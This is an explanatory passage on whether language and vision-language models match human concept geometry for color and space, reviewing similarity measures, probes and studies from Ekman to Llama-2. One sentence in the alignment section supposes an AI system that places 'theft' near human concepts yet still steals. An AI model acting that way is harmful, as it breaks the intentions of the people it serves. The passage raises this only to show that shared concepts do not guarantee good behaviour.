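# Do text-trained and multimodal AI models converge on human-like concept geometry?

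## What does it mean for a model and a person to share a concept geometry?

Concept geometry is the pattern of similarities and distances among a set of concepts. People judge orange closer to red than to green, and a hammer closer to a wrench than to a plum. With enough of these judgments, researchers can map the geometry of a whole set of concepts, as psychologists have done since at least the 1950s. An artificial neural network also has a geometry, because it turns each word or image it receives into a vector, a long list of numbers that researchers call a representation or an embedding. Anyone with access to the vectors can compute the distance between any two. Researchers can therefore measure how well a person's geometry matches that of a text-only model (a language model trained on text with no images, sound or other sensory data) or a vision-language model (trained on both text and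 images).

Color is the classic case. In 1954 the psychologist Gösta Ekman published similarity judgments of 14 colors by 31 people, who rated all 91 pairs on a five-point scale. According to the statistical software reference site RDocumentation, the scale ran from 0 for no similarity to 4 for identical. Groenen and van de Velden (2004), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, reprint the averages as dissimilarities, with 0 for identical colors and 1 for completely different ones. Violet at a wavelength of 434 nanometers and indigo at 445 differ by only 0.14, while green at 490 and orange at 610 differ by 0.98. Violet at 434 and red at 674 are the farthest apart in wavelength, yet their dissimilarity is 0.84, less than the 0.98 between violet and yellow. Colors arranged along a straight line could not have distances like these. When a computer program places the 14 colors on a flat map so that the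 distances fit the judgments, they form a ring, the familiar color wheel, even though the raters judged only two colors at a time.

### Measuring the geometry of human concepts

The technique behind the map is multidimensional scaling. Write δᵢⱼ for the dissimilarity between items i and j, and dᵢⱼ for the distance between their points on the map. The program starts from some arrangement of points and shifts them step by step to shrink the total mismatch, or raw stress:

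stress = Σ (δᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)², summed over all pairs

The analyst chooses the number of dimensions, usually two, because people can read a flat map. If only the order of the ratings is reliable, an ordinal version of the method keeps that order and ignores their exact sizes. The map's position and orientation are arbitrary, because shifting, rotating or mirroring it doesn't change any of the distances.

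A spatial map is one of several ways to represent similarity data. Shepard (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering*, pointed out that trees and clusters bring out aspects of the data that a spatial layout does not. Treating similarity as distance is also a fairly strong assumption, because distance is the same in both directions and human similarity judgments may not be. *The Limited Place in Cognitive Space* argues more generally that psychology relies too heavily on spatial models, whose form limits what they can capture.

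Direct ratings have practical troubles as well. The number of pairs grows as n(n − 1)/2, so 14 colors need 91 ratings but 1,854 objects need about 1.7 million. People also use rating scales differently, a difficulty that *VICE* (2022), a paper on modeling object similarity, gives as a reason to prefer forced choices. In the odd-one-out task a person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, collected about 1.45 million such choices over photographs of 1,854 objects. The third item supplies a context: people might group a tomato with milk if the alternative is a table, or with lipstick because both are red. To turn choices into a geometry, Zheng and colleagues gave each object a vector x, took the similarity Sᵢⱼ of two objects to be the dot product of their vectors,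 and fitted the vectors so as to predict the choices under this rule:

P(i and j stay together) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

The 1.45 million triplets are a little over 0.1% of all possible triplets. This can be enough because every triplet containing a tomato helps determine the tomato's position in the geometry.

An older approach asks people to list a concept's properties. For "hammer" they might write "is a tool" or "heavy", and two concepts count as close when their lists overlap. Researchers call collections of these lists feature norms, and one that Zheng and colleagues describe has 2,526 properties for 541 objects. The lists are incomplete. Hardly anyone writes down that a tomato can be thrown, for example, and people also omit properties that nearly everything shares. As *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) notes,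 feature listing and triplet choices over words can both be done entirely in language, so an experimenter can give a language model the same tasks as people.

### Reading a model's geometry

Elicited judgments are the scores or ratings a model gives when asked to do the task. In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) described each color by its hex code, the six-character code that web designers use. They asked for a dissimilarity rating between 0 and 7 for every pair, five times each, and averaged the answers. This method works even when a company keeps the model's internals closed, and it gives data in the same form as a person's ratings. However, it doesn't show how the model's internal states are arranged. A model could answer well by drawing on color theory in its training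 text, or by doing arithmetic on the codes. Kawakita and colleagues therefore also computed distances directly from standard color formulas, as a control.

A researcher with access to a model's internals can skip the question and measure distances among its representations directly. The researcher feeds in each word or image, records the vector at some layer of the network, and fills a table with the distance between every two vectors. *THINGSvision*, a software toolbox, offers several distance measures, including Euclidean distance, cosine distance (which depends on the angle between two vectors but not their lengths) and correlation distance. The choice of measure or layer can change the table. Internal distances show which distinctions are large in the model's states but not which of them affect its output, and large distinctions can hide a small but important one.

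A linear probe, which is a simple linear map trained to read a known quantity out of a model's representations, can find such a buried distinction. To probe for brightness, a researcher takes the vectors h for some color words, fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes close to each color's measured brightness, and then tests the formula on colors held back from the fitting. Success shows that the information is there in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it or that brightness has much to do with which colors lie near each other. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) draw this contrast for brain data in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*. They write that linear decoding detects categories the researcher defined beforehand, and that it describes the geometry less richly than a full table of distances.

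A probe can also succeed when the vectors have no meaningful relation to the property being predicted. If each vector has 4,000 entries and there are 14 colors, a linear map can normally reproduce any 14 brightness values exactly, even random ones. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They showed that a similarity score unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot distinguish between two representations whose vectors span as many dimensions as there are items. This is why researchers insist on testing probes on held-out items and prefer comparison measures that allow only rotation and overall rescaling.

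### Five measures and a six-item example

Take six items in two obvious clusters, three fruits and three tools, with invented distances for a person and a model.

| Pair | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| apple–pear | 2 | 4 |
| apple–plum | 3 | 3 |
| pear–plum | 4 | 2 |
| hammer–wrench | 2 | 4 |
| hammer–saw | 3 | 3 |
| wrench–saw | 4 | 2 |
| each of the nine fruit–tool pairs | 10 | 10 |

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** correlates two tables of pairwise distances over the same items. Each table is symmetric, so only the entries on one side of the diagonal count, 15 in this case:

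RSA = correlation(distances in table X, distances in table Y)

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two columns, with the last row counted nine times, is 0.96. Spearman's correlation, which compares only rankings and is more commonly used, is 0.85. Both are high because of the nine large distances between fruits and tools, even though the correlation within each cluster is −1. The person puts apple nearest to pear, while the model puts plum nearest to pear, and the same reversal occurs among the tools.

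A model and a person can agree on coarse structure, meaning the broad categories, without agreeing on fine structure, meaning the order of items within a category. Kawakita and colleagues warn that a correlation of 0.95 can occur with no item-level agreement. In the example, a table with no fine structure, with 3 for every pair within a cluster and 10 for every pair across clusters, would score 0.99 against the person's table by Pearson and 0.96 by Spearman. Nili and colleagues found in simulations that Spearman's correlation can rank such category-only tables above the true one. They recommend Kendall's τ_A, which counts the comparisons that come out in the same order in both tables, subtracts those that come out reversed, and gives no credit for ties. The simplest safeguard is to compute the correlation within categories as well.

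RSA is useful because it lets researchers compare a brain with a network without working out which neuron corresponds to which unit. *Representational geometry* calls this the "representational dissimilarity trick". But RSA discards the vectors and the overall scale of the distances, and it relies on the assumption that "apple" in one table corresponds to "apple" in the other.

**Centered kernel alignment (CKA)** is a score of overall agreement between two sets of representations. Let X and Y hold one row per item and one column per unit, each column shifted to average zero. In the common linear version,

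CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a helpful picture: lay out each system's item-by-item similarities as one long vector, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two. It runs from 0 to 1, and neither rotation nor uniform rescaling affects it. Kornblith and colleagues also rewrote the formula as a sum over pairs of directions, one from each representation, with each pair weighted by the product of the variances along them. If two matching directions each have ten times the variance of another matching pair, they count a hundred times as much. The largest directions therefore dominate, and those usually separate broad categories. For six points with the distances in the table, linear CKA comes to 0.99.

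**The mutual nearest-neighbor score** looks only at who is close to whom. It is the share of each item's k closest neighbors that two representations have in common, averaged over the n items:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₓ(i) ∩ Nᵧ(i)| / k

Here Nₓ(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbors in X. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prefer this score to CKA partly because the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. The score leaves out distant pairs, exact distances, and the order of the k neighbors. Leaving out the order makes a large difference in the six-item example. With k = 2, every item's neighbors are the other two members of its cluster in both tables, so the score is 1. With k = 1, the score is 0 because every item's nearest neighbor differs between the tables. A "local" agreement score is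 therefore hard to interpret without knowing k and how many similar items the test set contains.

**Procrustes rotation** works on coordinates. It turns one cloud of points, mirroring it if necessary, until it lies as close as possible to the other, and reports what is left over:

distance = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖, where Q is a rotation or reflection

Both clouds must have the same number of dimensions, and each point's partner must be known in advance. The comparison ignores orientation, which is appropriate because a map from multidimensional scaling has no meaningful orientation. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) convert the distance into a similarity score, with 1 as a perfect fit. The example scores 0.73 on that scale, so the reversals leave a noticeable mismatch.

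**Gromov-Wasserstein matching** drops the assumption that the pairing is known. Given two distance tables D and D′ with the labels removed, it looks for the assignment that best preserves distances:

cost = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Γᵢₖ is the weight with which item i in one table is matched to item k in the other. The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so Kawakita and colleagues ran it 500 times from different starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch between the tables. Only after that does the researcher restore the labels and calculate the matching rate, the percentage of items matched to themselves. For 93 colors, the rate expected by chance is about 1 percent.

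For the fruits and tools, the method finds a match with zero cost, but it swaps apple with plum and hammer with saw. Only pear and wrench are matched correctly, for a matching rate of 2 in 6. The method could equally well match all the fruits to tools, since the two clusters have the same internal distances, and then the rate would be zero. So a low cost shows only that the two shapes are alike. The matching rate is a demanding test of fine structure, but it can fail when the shape is symmetric. A perfectly even color ring would fit itself at many rotations, and only irregularities in the ring would make it possible to identify which point is red.

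Similarity scores depend heavily on what each formula leaves out, and Ding, Denain and Steinhardt report in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that widely used measures often disagree on basic observations. Gröger and colleagues argue that raw scores also need correcting for chance and for the practice of reporting only the best-matching layers.

### The noise ceiling

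People do not agree perfectly with one another, or even with themselves when asked again, so no model can match them all. The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach, given how much people agree. A score of 0.7 may be poor or close to the best possible, depending on that ceiling.

For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound on the noise ceiling. For the upper bound, they average everyone's distance tables (after suitable rescaling) and correlate that average with each person's own table. This overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that person's data. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's, which slightly underestimates the ceiling. A model that scores below the lower bound is missing something about people. If a model reaches the lower bound but both bounds are far below 1, the next step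 is to collect better human data.

Odd-one-out choices allow a more direct estimate. Zheng and colleagues showed the same triplets to many people and kept 614 that had at least 20 answers each. A predictor that always named the majority's choice would have been right 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The 67.3 percent ceiling applies only to that set of triplets. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* used different words and a different form of the triplet task, and reported average agreement between people of 75 percent.

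A ceiling has to fit the claim it supports, so claims about fine structure need a ceiling computed within categories. A ceiling computed over a whole table can be high even if people barely agree on how the fruits are ordered, because everyone agrees that plums are unlike saws.

### Agreement with whom?

The same formulas can compare any two systems. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes them as comparisons between a system A and a system B, each with its own measurements. This makes it easy to confuse agreement between models with agreement between models and people. Huh and colleagues argue that AI models are converging on a shared representation, but their main evidence compares models with models. Whether models agree with people is a separate question, and answering one doesn't answer the other. If a second model had exactly the same distances as the model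 in the table, the two would agree perfectly on every measure, but both would have the fruits in the wrong order. Two models can also each correlate at 0.7 with people and hardly correlate with each other, because each may capture a different part of the human pattern.

Agreement in geometry also doesn't determine how a system behaves. A system can still steal even if it places "theft" exactly where people do, near "fraud" and far from "gift".

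AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. They care about concept geometry because instructions and corrections rely on concepts such as harm or consent, and are of little use if the system draws the boundaries of those concepts differently than people do. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide range of minds learning about the same world form the same high-level concepts that people use. If this is true, ordinary training might produce some of the needed agreement on concepts without anyone having to specify it.

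## How much of human color similarity can be recovered from text?

A text-only model gets no visual input, so anything it learns about the color wheel must come from words. People blind from birth are in a somewhat similar position, and psychologists tested them on color decades before language models existed.

### What people born blind know about color

Early studies of blind people's color knowledge conflicted. In an experiment by the psychologists Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper, six adults blind from birth and 14 sighted adults judged the similarity of all 36 pairs of nine color names. The sighted adults' judgments formed a circle in the order of the spectrum, while the blind adults' judgments formed only two clusters, one of warm colors and one of cool. Marmor (1978), in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, ran a similar experiment with more people: 16 college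 students who had been totally blind since infancy, 16 who had lost their sight at around age 15, and 16 with normal vision. Each student sorted the 36 pairs from most to least similar. The students blind since infancy also produced a color wheel, except that two pairs of neighbors were swapped, gold with yellow and purple with violet.

But the students born blind agreed with one another much less than the sighted students did. A two-dimensional map accounted for 79 percent of the variance in the sighted students' rankings but only 44 percent for those born blind. The blind group's wheel explained 83 percent of one member's rankings and 8 percent of another's. Some of them evidently knew the wheel about as well as a sighted person, while others hardly knew it.

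A person could produce this result just by memorizing the order of the rainbow. Five of the students born blind told Marmor they had thought of the rainbow, the spectrum or a color wheel, and ten said they had not, but both groups produced about equally good circles. Most of the students remembered learning about colors from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, or from advice on how to dress. Marmor concluded that they had learned how color names relate to one another without learning to identify the things the names apply to.

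Shepard and Cooper also tested color-blind people in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992). Color-blind participants produced the normal circle when they ranked color names, but the circle collapsed along its red–green direction when they ranked the colors themselves. They had apparently learned the normal structure from words rather than from their own vision. The totally blind participants' results all fell outside the range for people with normal color vision, although some overlapped with those of the color-blind participants.

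Red and green also stand out in later work. In *How the Blind Hear Colour*, Saysani (2019) asked blind and sighted people to match tones of different pitch to named colors. The two groups chose much the same tones, except that blind participants did not distinguish red from green. In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age also think red is heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

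Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University has studied reasoning about color as well as color associations. The group found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to have the same color, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). In *Redder reds, redder purples, but not redder blues*, 20 blind and 15 sighted adults rated sentences that compared two objects. Both groups found "redder" most natural when both objects were red. But blind people may not use their color knowledge unless asked. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, most blind participants could name the colors of fruits and vegetables accurately but did not use color when they sorted the same foods into groups.

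### Color words in early language models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether text-only models have anything like this wheel. Their benchmark for human color perception was CIELAB, a three-dimensional color space built so that distance roughly matches perceived difference. Its axes are lightness, red against green, and blue against yellow. An earlier project had asked 51 Americans to name each of 330 standard color samples, known as Munsell chips. For each color word, such as "green", Abdou and colleagues averaged the CIELAB positions of all the chips that people had given that name. They kept the 18 most common words.

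For the model side of the comparison, the researchers used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, text-only models that are tiny by current standards. The researchers fed in each color word alone, in random sentences from the web, or in simple templates such as "the skirt is red" with many different objects. The 18 words form 153 pairs, and they compared the two tables of pairs by representational similarity analysis (RSA), using Kendall's rank correlation.

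The agreement was weak but better than chance. The best layers of BERT and ELECTRA scored between 0.23 and 0.26 when the color words appeared in sentences. A score of 0.25 means that the two tables agree on the order of about five comparisons in eight, where four would be expected by chance. The highest score in the paper, 0.33, came from RoBERTa when it was given the color words in isolation. That score deserves little weight because it came from the best layer, and the average across layers in that condition was close to zero. Abdou and colleagues also examined which colors drove the correlations. In both BERT and CIELAB, violet had purple, lavender and pink among its nearest neighbors and olive and black among its farthest. They found no consistent agreement on the order of colors within such clusters. These models therefore captured coarse structure, similar to the warm and cool clusters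 of Shepard and Cooper's six blind adults.

Much simpler methods did almost as well. One baseline represented each color word by how strongly it is associated with each word that appears within one to three words of it, and scored between 0.11 and 0.17. Another, fastText, which learns one fixed vector per word, scored 0.23. Model size helped, since four smaller versions of BERT scored from 0.08 to 0.16. Training on images did not help in a preliminary check, where VisualBERT and VideoBERT, two early models that combine vision and language, gave much the same results as the text-only models.

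Text-trained models' representations of warm colors matched human perception more closely than those of cool colors. Abdou and colleagues connect this to the finding that, across languages, listeners need fewer guesses to identify the color a speaker means when that color is warm. One explanation is that the objects people care about tend to be warm-colored and backgrounds tend to be cool, so people have more reason to talk precisely about reds and yellows. Alignment was also better for color words that modify many different nouns than for those that often occur in fixed phrases such as "Red Army" and "Black Death".

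The same paper also reports scores that look much higher. A linear probe from the models' vectors to CIELAB coordinates explained about three-quarters of the variance, after subtracting what it could explain when the researchers shuffled the colors. The scores differ partly because explained variance and Kendall's correlation are different quantities, and partly because of where the models keep color information. Abdou and colleagues found that 30 to 40 of the vectors' roughly one thousand dimensions were enough to explain about 0.7 of the variance. The other dimensions carry information such as grammar and topic. RSA as the researchers ran it includes all of the dimensions, while a probe can ignore those that don't help it predict color.

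There is a more troubling explanation for the high probe scores, which has to do with what went into the probe. It predicted the color of individual chips, and a chip is not a word, so the researchers built a vector for each chip out of the names people had given it:

chip vector = Σ (share of answers that used word w) × (model's vector for w)

A chip that 30 people called green and 21 called blue gets a vector a bit more than halfway from "blue" to "green". The probe only needs to send each of the 18 word vectors to a suitable place in color space. The chips then fall into position between them, because the proportions come from people who could see the chips. With a thousand dimensions and only 18 words, even word vectors with no color structure could score well. Shuffling the colors doesn't expose this problem, because it also breaks the link between chips and human names. The baselines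 fit this reading, since the crude word-association vectors scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the probe, against at most 0.78 for BERT and ELECTRA. RSA is better evidence because it involves no fitting and no human names on the model's side, and it shows only a faint color wheel.

### GPT-4 and the hex-code problem

Two years later, Kawakita and colleagues reported results that seemed completely different. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the dissimilarity of 93 colors and compared the ratings with those of 426 people with typical color vision. They also had ratings from 257 people with red–green color blindness, and they computed distances in CIELAB and in RGB, the red-green-blue coordinates that screens use. The table shows how well each set of ratings or distances agreed with the ratings from people with typical vision. The last column gives the result of Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which pairs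 the colors in two sets using only the distances within each set.

| Compared with people with typical color vision | Spearman correlation | Colors correctly matched, of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 (91.4%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 (11.8%) |
| CIELAB distances | 0.71 | 4 (4.3%) |
| RGB distances | 0.60 | 5 (5.4%) |
| People with red–green color blindness | 0.57 | 7 (7.5%) |

GPT-4 correlates with human color similarity only slightly better than a standard color formula does, but it does far better at matching than everything else tested, including color-blind people who were looking at the colors. GPT-3.5 did poorly at matching, but its wrong matches tended to be similar colors.

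Kawakita and colleagues identified each color to the models by its hex code, which is a set of coordinates, so the 91.4 percent should not be read as the amount of color structure that text can teach. In the code FF8000, which is an orange, the first two characters give the amount of red (255 on a scale from 0 to 255, written in base 16), the next two green (128), and the last two blue (0). GPT-4 therefore received three measurements of each color it judged, while Marmor's blind students had to work from words like "orange".

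The RGB and CIELAB rows partly address this worry. GPT-4's answers matched people's better than either formula did, so it wasn't simply calculating the distance between two codes. But the controls rule out only those two calculations. GPT-4 could have used the numbers to work out that FF8000 is a strong orange and then relied on what it had read about oranges and reds. In that case, its knowledge of how colors relate came from text, but it identified each color from the code, as a sighted person would by looking.

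Hex codes also make it less clear what "trained on text" means. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024), in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations*, point out that web pages contain these codes in the markup that draws their images, beside text about what the images show. A model that reads enough of these pages can learn which colors go with which things without seeing them. They asked GPT-4 to rate how strongly 71 colors, given as hex codes, go with 70 concepts ranging from "banana" to "justice". Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.67 on average, against a ceiling of 0.93 set by the agreement between two halves of the human raters. For individual concepts, the correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.93. Arithmetic on the codes could not produce these associations, because the digits contain no information about what color bananas are.

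Using ordinary color names avoids this problem. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) did this, and GPT-4's correlation with human judgments fell only from 0.84 to 0.79. That is good evidence that the model doesn't need numeric color codes to get the broad layout right. It doesn't show whether the model gets the fine structure right, because a correlation of that size can mean little, as the table above shows. Marjieh and colleagues also put worked examples in their prompts, which gave the model some guidance on how people use the scale. Kawakita and colleagues gave no examples, so examples can't explain their matching result.

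The other difficulty is that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text, and Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that its ratings may reflect both. GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, matched 11 colors. GPT-4 matched 85, but it differs from GPT-3.5 in both scale and exposure to images, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one. Showing GPT-4's vision version the color patches gave a slightly lower matching rate than giving it the color codes, which indicates that the codes were at least as useful as pictures when the model was answering. This result doesn't show whether the model originally learned color similarity from text or images.

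### Color inside newer open models

Kawakita and colleagues could study only GPT-4's answers. In *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026) examined the internal representations of six open models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Five are text-only: two versions of Gemma 2 and one model each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The sixth, PaliGemma2-3B, is a vision-language model.

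The inputs were names that people had given to particular colors. About 8,500 came from a color-naming study in ten languages and were mostly practical, like "dark green". Another 21,000 came from a website where users invent names. Some of these were very inventive, such as one French speaker's "petite amie" ("girlfriend"). At every layer of a model, the researchers averaged the vectors for all the words in each name, then used CKA to compare the results with the colors' positions in CIELAB.

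The scores were low, between about 0 and 0.2. They peaked in the first six layers and had dropped by about 80 percent at the last one. For Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the best match on the English names was at layer 0, where the model has only looked up a stored vector for each word. Because the number of colors affects the score, the researchers repeated the test on samples of 122 colors, the size of their set of Munsell chips. The peaks were then 0.20 to 0.26, and the scores still declined toward the last layer.

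Names that contained a basic color term such as "red" or "green" did much better, with peaks of 0.31 to 0.41 compared with 0.07 to 0.10 for the rest. Loyola and colleagues take this to mean that perceptual structure appears mainly when the wording evokes a standard color category. However, shared words may explain some of the advantage. "Dark green" and "light green" share a word, so their averaged vectors will be close together whether or not the model represents green as near turquoise.

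Agreement between languages was considerably higher. When the researchers compared a model's geometry for the same colors named in two languages, the average score was between 0.56 and 0.71 at layer 0 and between 0.29 and 0.56 at the last layer. They conclude that the models have learned a geometry of color language that is partly the same across languages, rather than the geometry of color perception. The contrast is real but probably somewhat inflated, because both geometries come from the same model, which will have the same quirks in French as in Spanish, and because related languages often spell their color words alike. A high score between languages also doesn't show that the model's geometry resembles that of people.

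Training on images made no obvious difference. In the cross-language test, PaliGemma2-3B fell from 0.56 at the first layer to 0.34 at the last. The smaller Gemma 2 model, which has the same number of layers, fell similarly, from 0.60 to 0.30. Loyola and colleagues break down agreement with CIELAB only for the five text-only models. They leave open whether training on images makes a model's later layers more perceptual, and the one vision-language model in their sample would hardly be enough to settle it.

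As in the BERT-era work, linear probes gave more favorable results. A probe on Mistral's sixth layer distinguished warm colors from cool ones with 96.7 percent accuracy. But this is the coarsest division of colors, and Shepard and Cooper's six blind adults made it without producing a color wheel. Loyola and colleagues also argue that probes are most accurate at the layers where geometry is closest to CIELAB, but the evidence for this is weak. Of the 120 correlations they computed between geometry and probe accuracy, 15 were significant, and chance alone would produce about six.

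### Why the answers look more human than the internal states

GPT-4's answers track human color similarity, while the distances among Mistral's internal states barely resemble a map of human color vision. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different models. Nobody has shown that GPT-4's internal states resemble human color vision as weakly as Mistral's do, or that Mistral's answers match human judgments as well as GPT-4's do. Still, there are good reasons to expect a gap between answers and internal states even within one model.

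Most importantly, a model answering a question doesn't have to use the overall distance between two vectors. If color occupies a few dozen dimensions out of thousands, later layers can read only those dimensions, just as a probe does. The collapse at the last layer also doesn't have to mean that the model lacks information about color similarity. Loyola and colleagues favor the explanation that the last layer serves to predict the next word. The word after "dull teal" depends very little on whether teal is closer to green or to blue.

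Using CIELAB as the measure also makes the internal states look worse than they are. CIELAB only approximates human judgment, and in Kawakita and colleagues' data it matched only 4 of 93 colors with real people. It seems to be a reasonable guide to small differences, but people tend to see colors beyond a certain distance as simply different, while CIELAB distances keep increasing. A model that agreed with people perfectly would therefore still fall short of a perfect score. Loyola and colleagues also did not estimate a noise ceiling. A sighted person who read the name "girlfriend" could not recover the color its author had in mind, and it is unclear how much better than 0.2 a person would do on the whole list. Loyola and colleagues advise treating their CKA scores as comparisons between layers and not as absolute measures of grounding, which seems right.

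The weak geometry still matters. The blind participants knew the colors of vegetables but did not sort by them, which shows that people can have knowledge available without organizing their concepts around it. The same may be true of text-only models. A direct test would be to ask a model to compare two colors by name and measure its states while it works out the answer, rather than while it reads an isolated phrase.

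Newer tests of models' answers on tasks other than rating similarity give mixed results. In a study described in Neuroscience News' *Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?*, color-blind and color-seeing adults picked very similar colors for made-up words and abstract concepts. GPT's choices were highly self-consistent but differed considerably from both groups'. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque (2026) had models play a board game in which players guess a color from a verbal clue. A baseline with nonsense clues indicated that many of the models' errors on real words reflect built-in preferences for certain colors rather than misunderstanding of the words.

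The most relevant recent work on fine structure uses networks that process images. In *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026), Wickramanayaka and Oizumi compared sixteen networks with human color judgments, using both RSA and Gromov-Wasserstein matching, and found that CLIP came closest to the fine detail of the human pattern. CLIP learns by matching images to their captions, so its success can't be attributed to text alone. None of these newer studies repeats the matching test on a text-only model with color names instead of codes. The best available result for text alone is still GPT-3.5's 11 matched colors out of 93, and that test gave the model the colors' coordinates.

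## What spatial structure do text-trained models hold?

Spatial knowledge comes in at least three kinds. One is the layout of places on a map, such as how far Memphis is from Chicago. Another is the meaning of relation words like "left", "above" and "inside". A third is the arrangement of a particular scene, such as a room with a lamp on a table beside a bed. Memphis is mentioned very often and its location is fixed, so a model can learn its position during training. A scene may appear in only one paragraph, so the model has to infer the layout while processing it. Maps are the easiest of the three to test because the right answers are known.

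### City maps from newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, mapped 50 large US cities using three to five million words of news stories from each of three newspapers. They applied latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words and paragraphs into 300 numbers per word, so that cities appearing in similar contexts get similar numbers. Multidimensional scaling then turned the similarities into a flat map, though this method can't determine which way is north. Depending on the newspaper, positions along one axis correlated with true longitude at 0.29 to 0.61, and positions along the other with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44. The map is rough, but the articles it was built from weren't about geography.

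The same paper compares the newspaper maps with the average placements of 28 students in Memphis, who marked the cities on a blank sheet. The students' placements correlated with the true coordinates at just over 0.8 and with the newspaper maps at 0.40 to 0.59. All six correlations with the newspaper maps (three newspapers, two axes) were higher than expected if the maps had only the true locations in common. For latitude in the *New York Times*, for example, the expected correlation was about 0.40 × 0.83 = 0.33, and the actual one was 0.59. Newspaper text may therefore contain some of the same distortions as people's mental maps, although with 50 cities a few outliers such as Honolulu could have a large effect.

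### Coordinates inside Llama-2

Large language models allow a much more accurate reconstruction. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, collected the names of 39,585 places around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. The lists include cities, lakes, bridges and schools. They fed each name into the text-only Llama-2 models, recorded the vector at the end of the name at every layer, and fitted a linear probe by ridge regression, which chooses the weights W that minimize

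‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

A holds one vector per place, Y holds the latitudes and longitudes, and λ penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. The table shows the share of variance (R²) that the probes explained for places not used to fit them.

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
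| Llama-2, 70 billion | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then leveled off. Six smaller Pythia models did clearly worse, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because they were trained on much less text. Accuracy barely improved with a more flexible, nonlinear probe or when the prompt asked for the latitude and longitude. However, about a quarter of the world place names included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", which reveals the rough location.

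### A map or a list of countries?

A probe could get scores like these from a model that has no map and stores only which country each place is in. Because the probe is fitted to true coordinates, it can learn one position per country and put every city there. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection and tested it by leaving whole countries, US states or New York boroughs out of the fitting. For each place, they measured error as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The error rose from 0.12 to 0.19 for states and from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance, for boroughs.

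The probe tended to place held-out countries in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own map and that the probe memorizes how to convert it into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of region labels could produce the same result.

*World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) takes the objection further, using the same world places. Static word vectors, such as fastText's, predicted a place's coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 when averaged over the words in its name. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear probe can recover coordinates from such vectors when how often two places occur together depends on the distance between them. A predictor given only each place's country scored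 0.96 to 0.97, higher than any Llama-2 model, so R² on this dataset mostly measures how well places are sorted into countries. Within countries, the smallest Llama-2 model's predictions correlated with true latitude at only 0.35 and with longitude at 0.23.

Barenholtz also held out entire continents, and every representation then did worse than guessing the average location. This is a very harsh test because a probe fitted without the Americas has to extrapolate to longitudes it has never seen. But when Barenholtz removed everything in Llama-2's vectors that country membership could predict, a new probe still ordered places within their countries, with correlations of about 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Llama-2 therefore seems to hold some geography finer than country labels, but the headline R² is almost no guide to how much.

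### Does the model use its coordinates?

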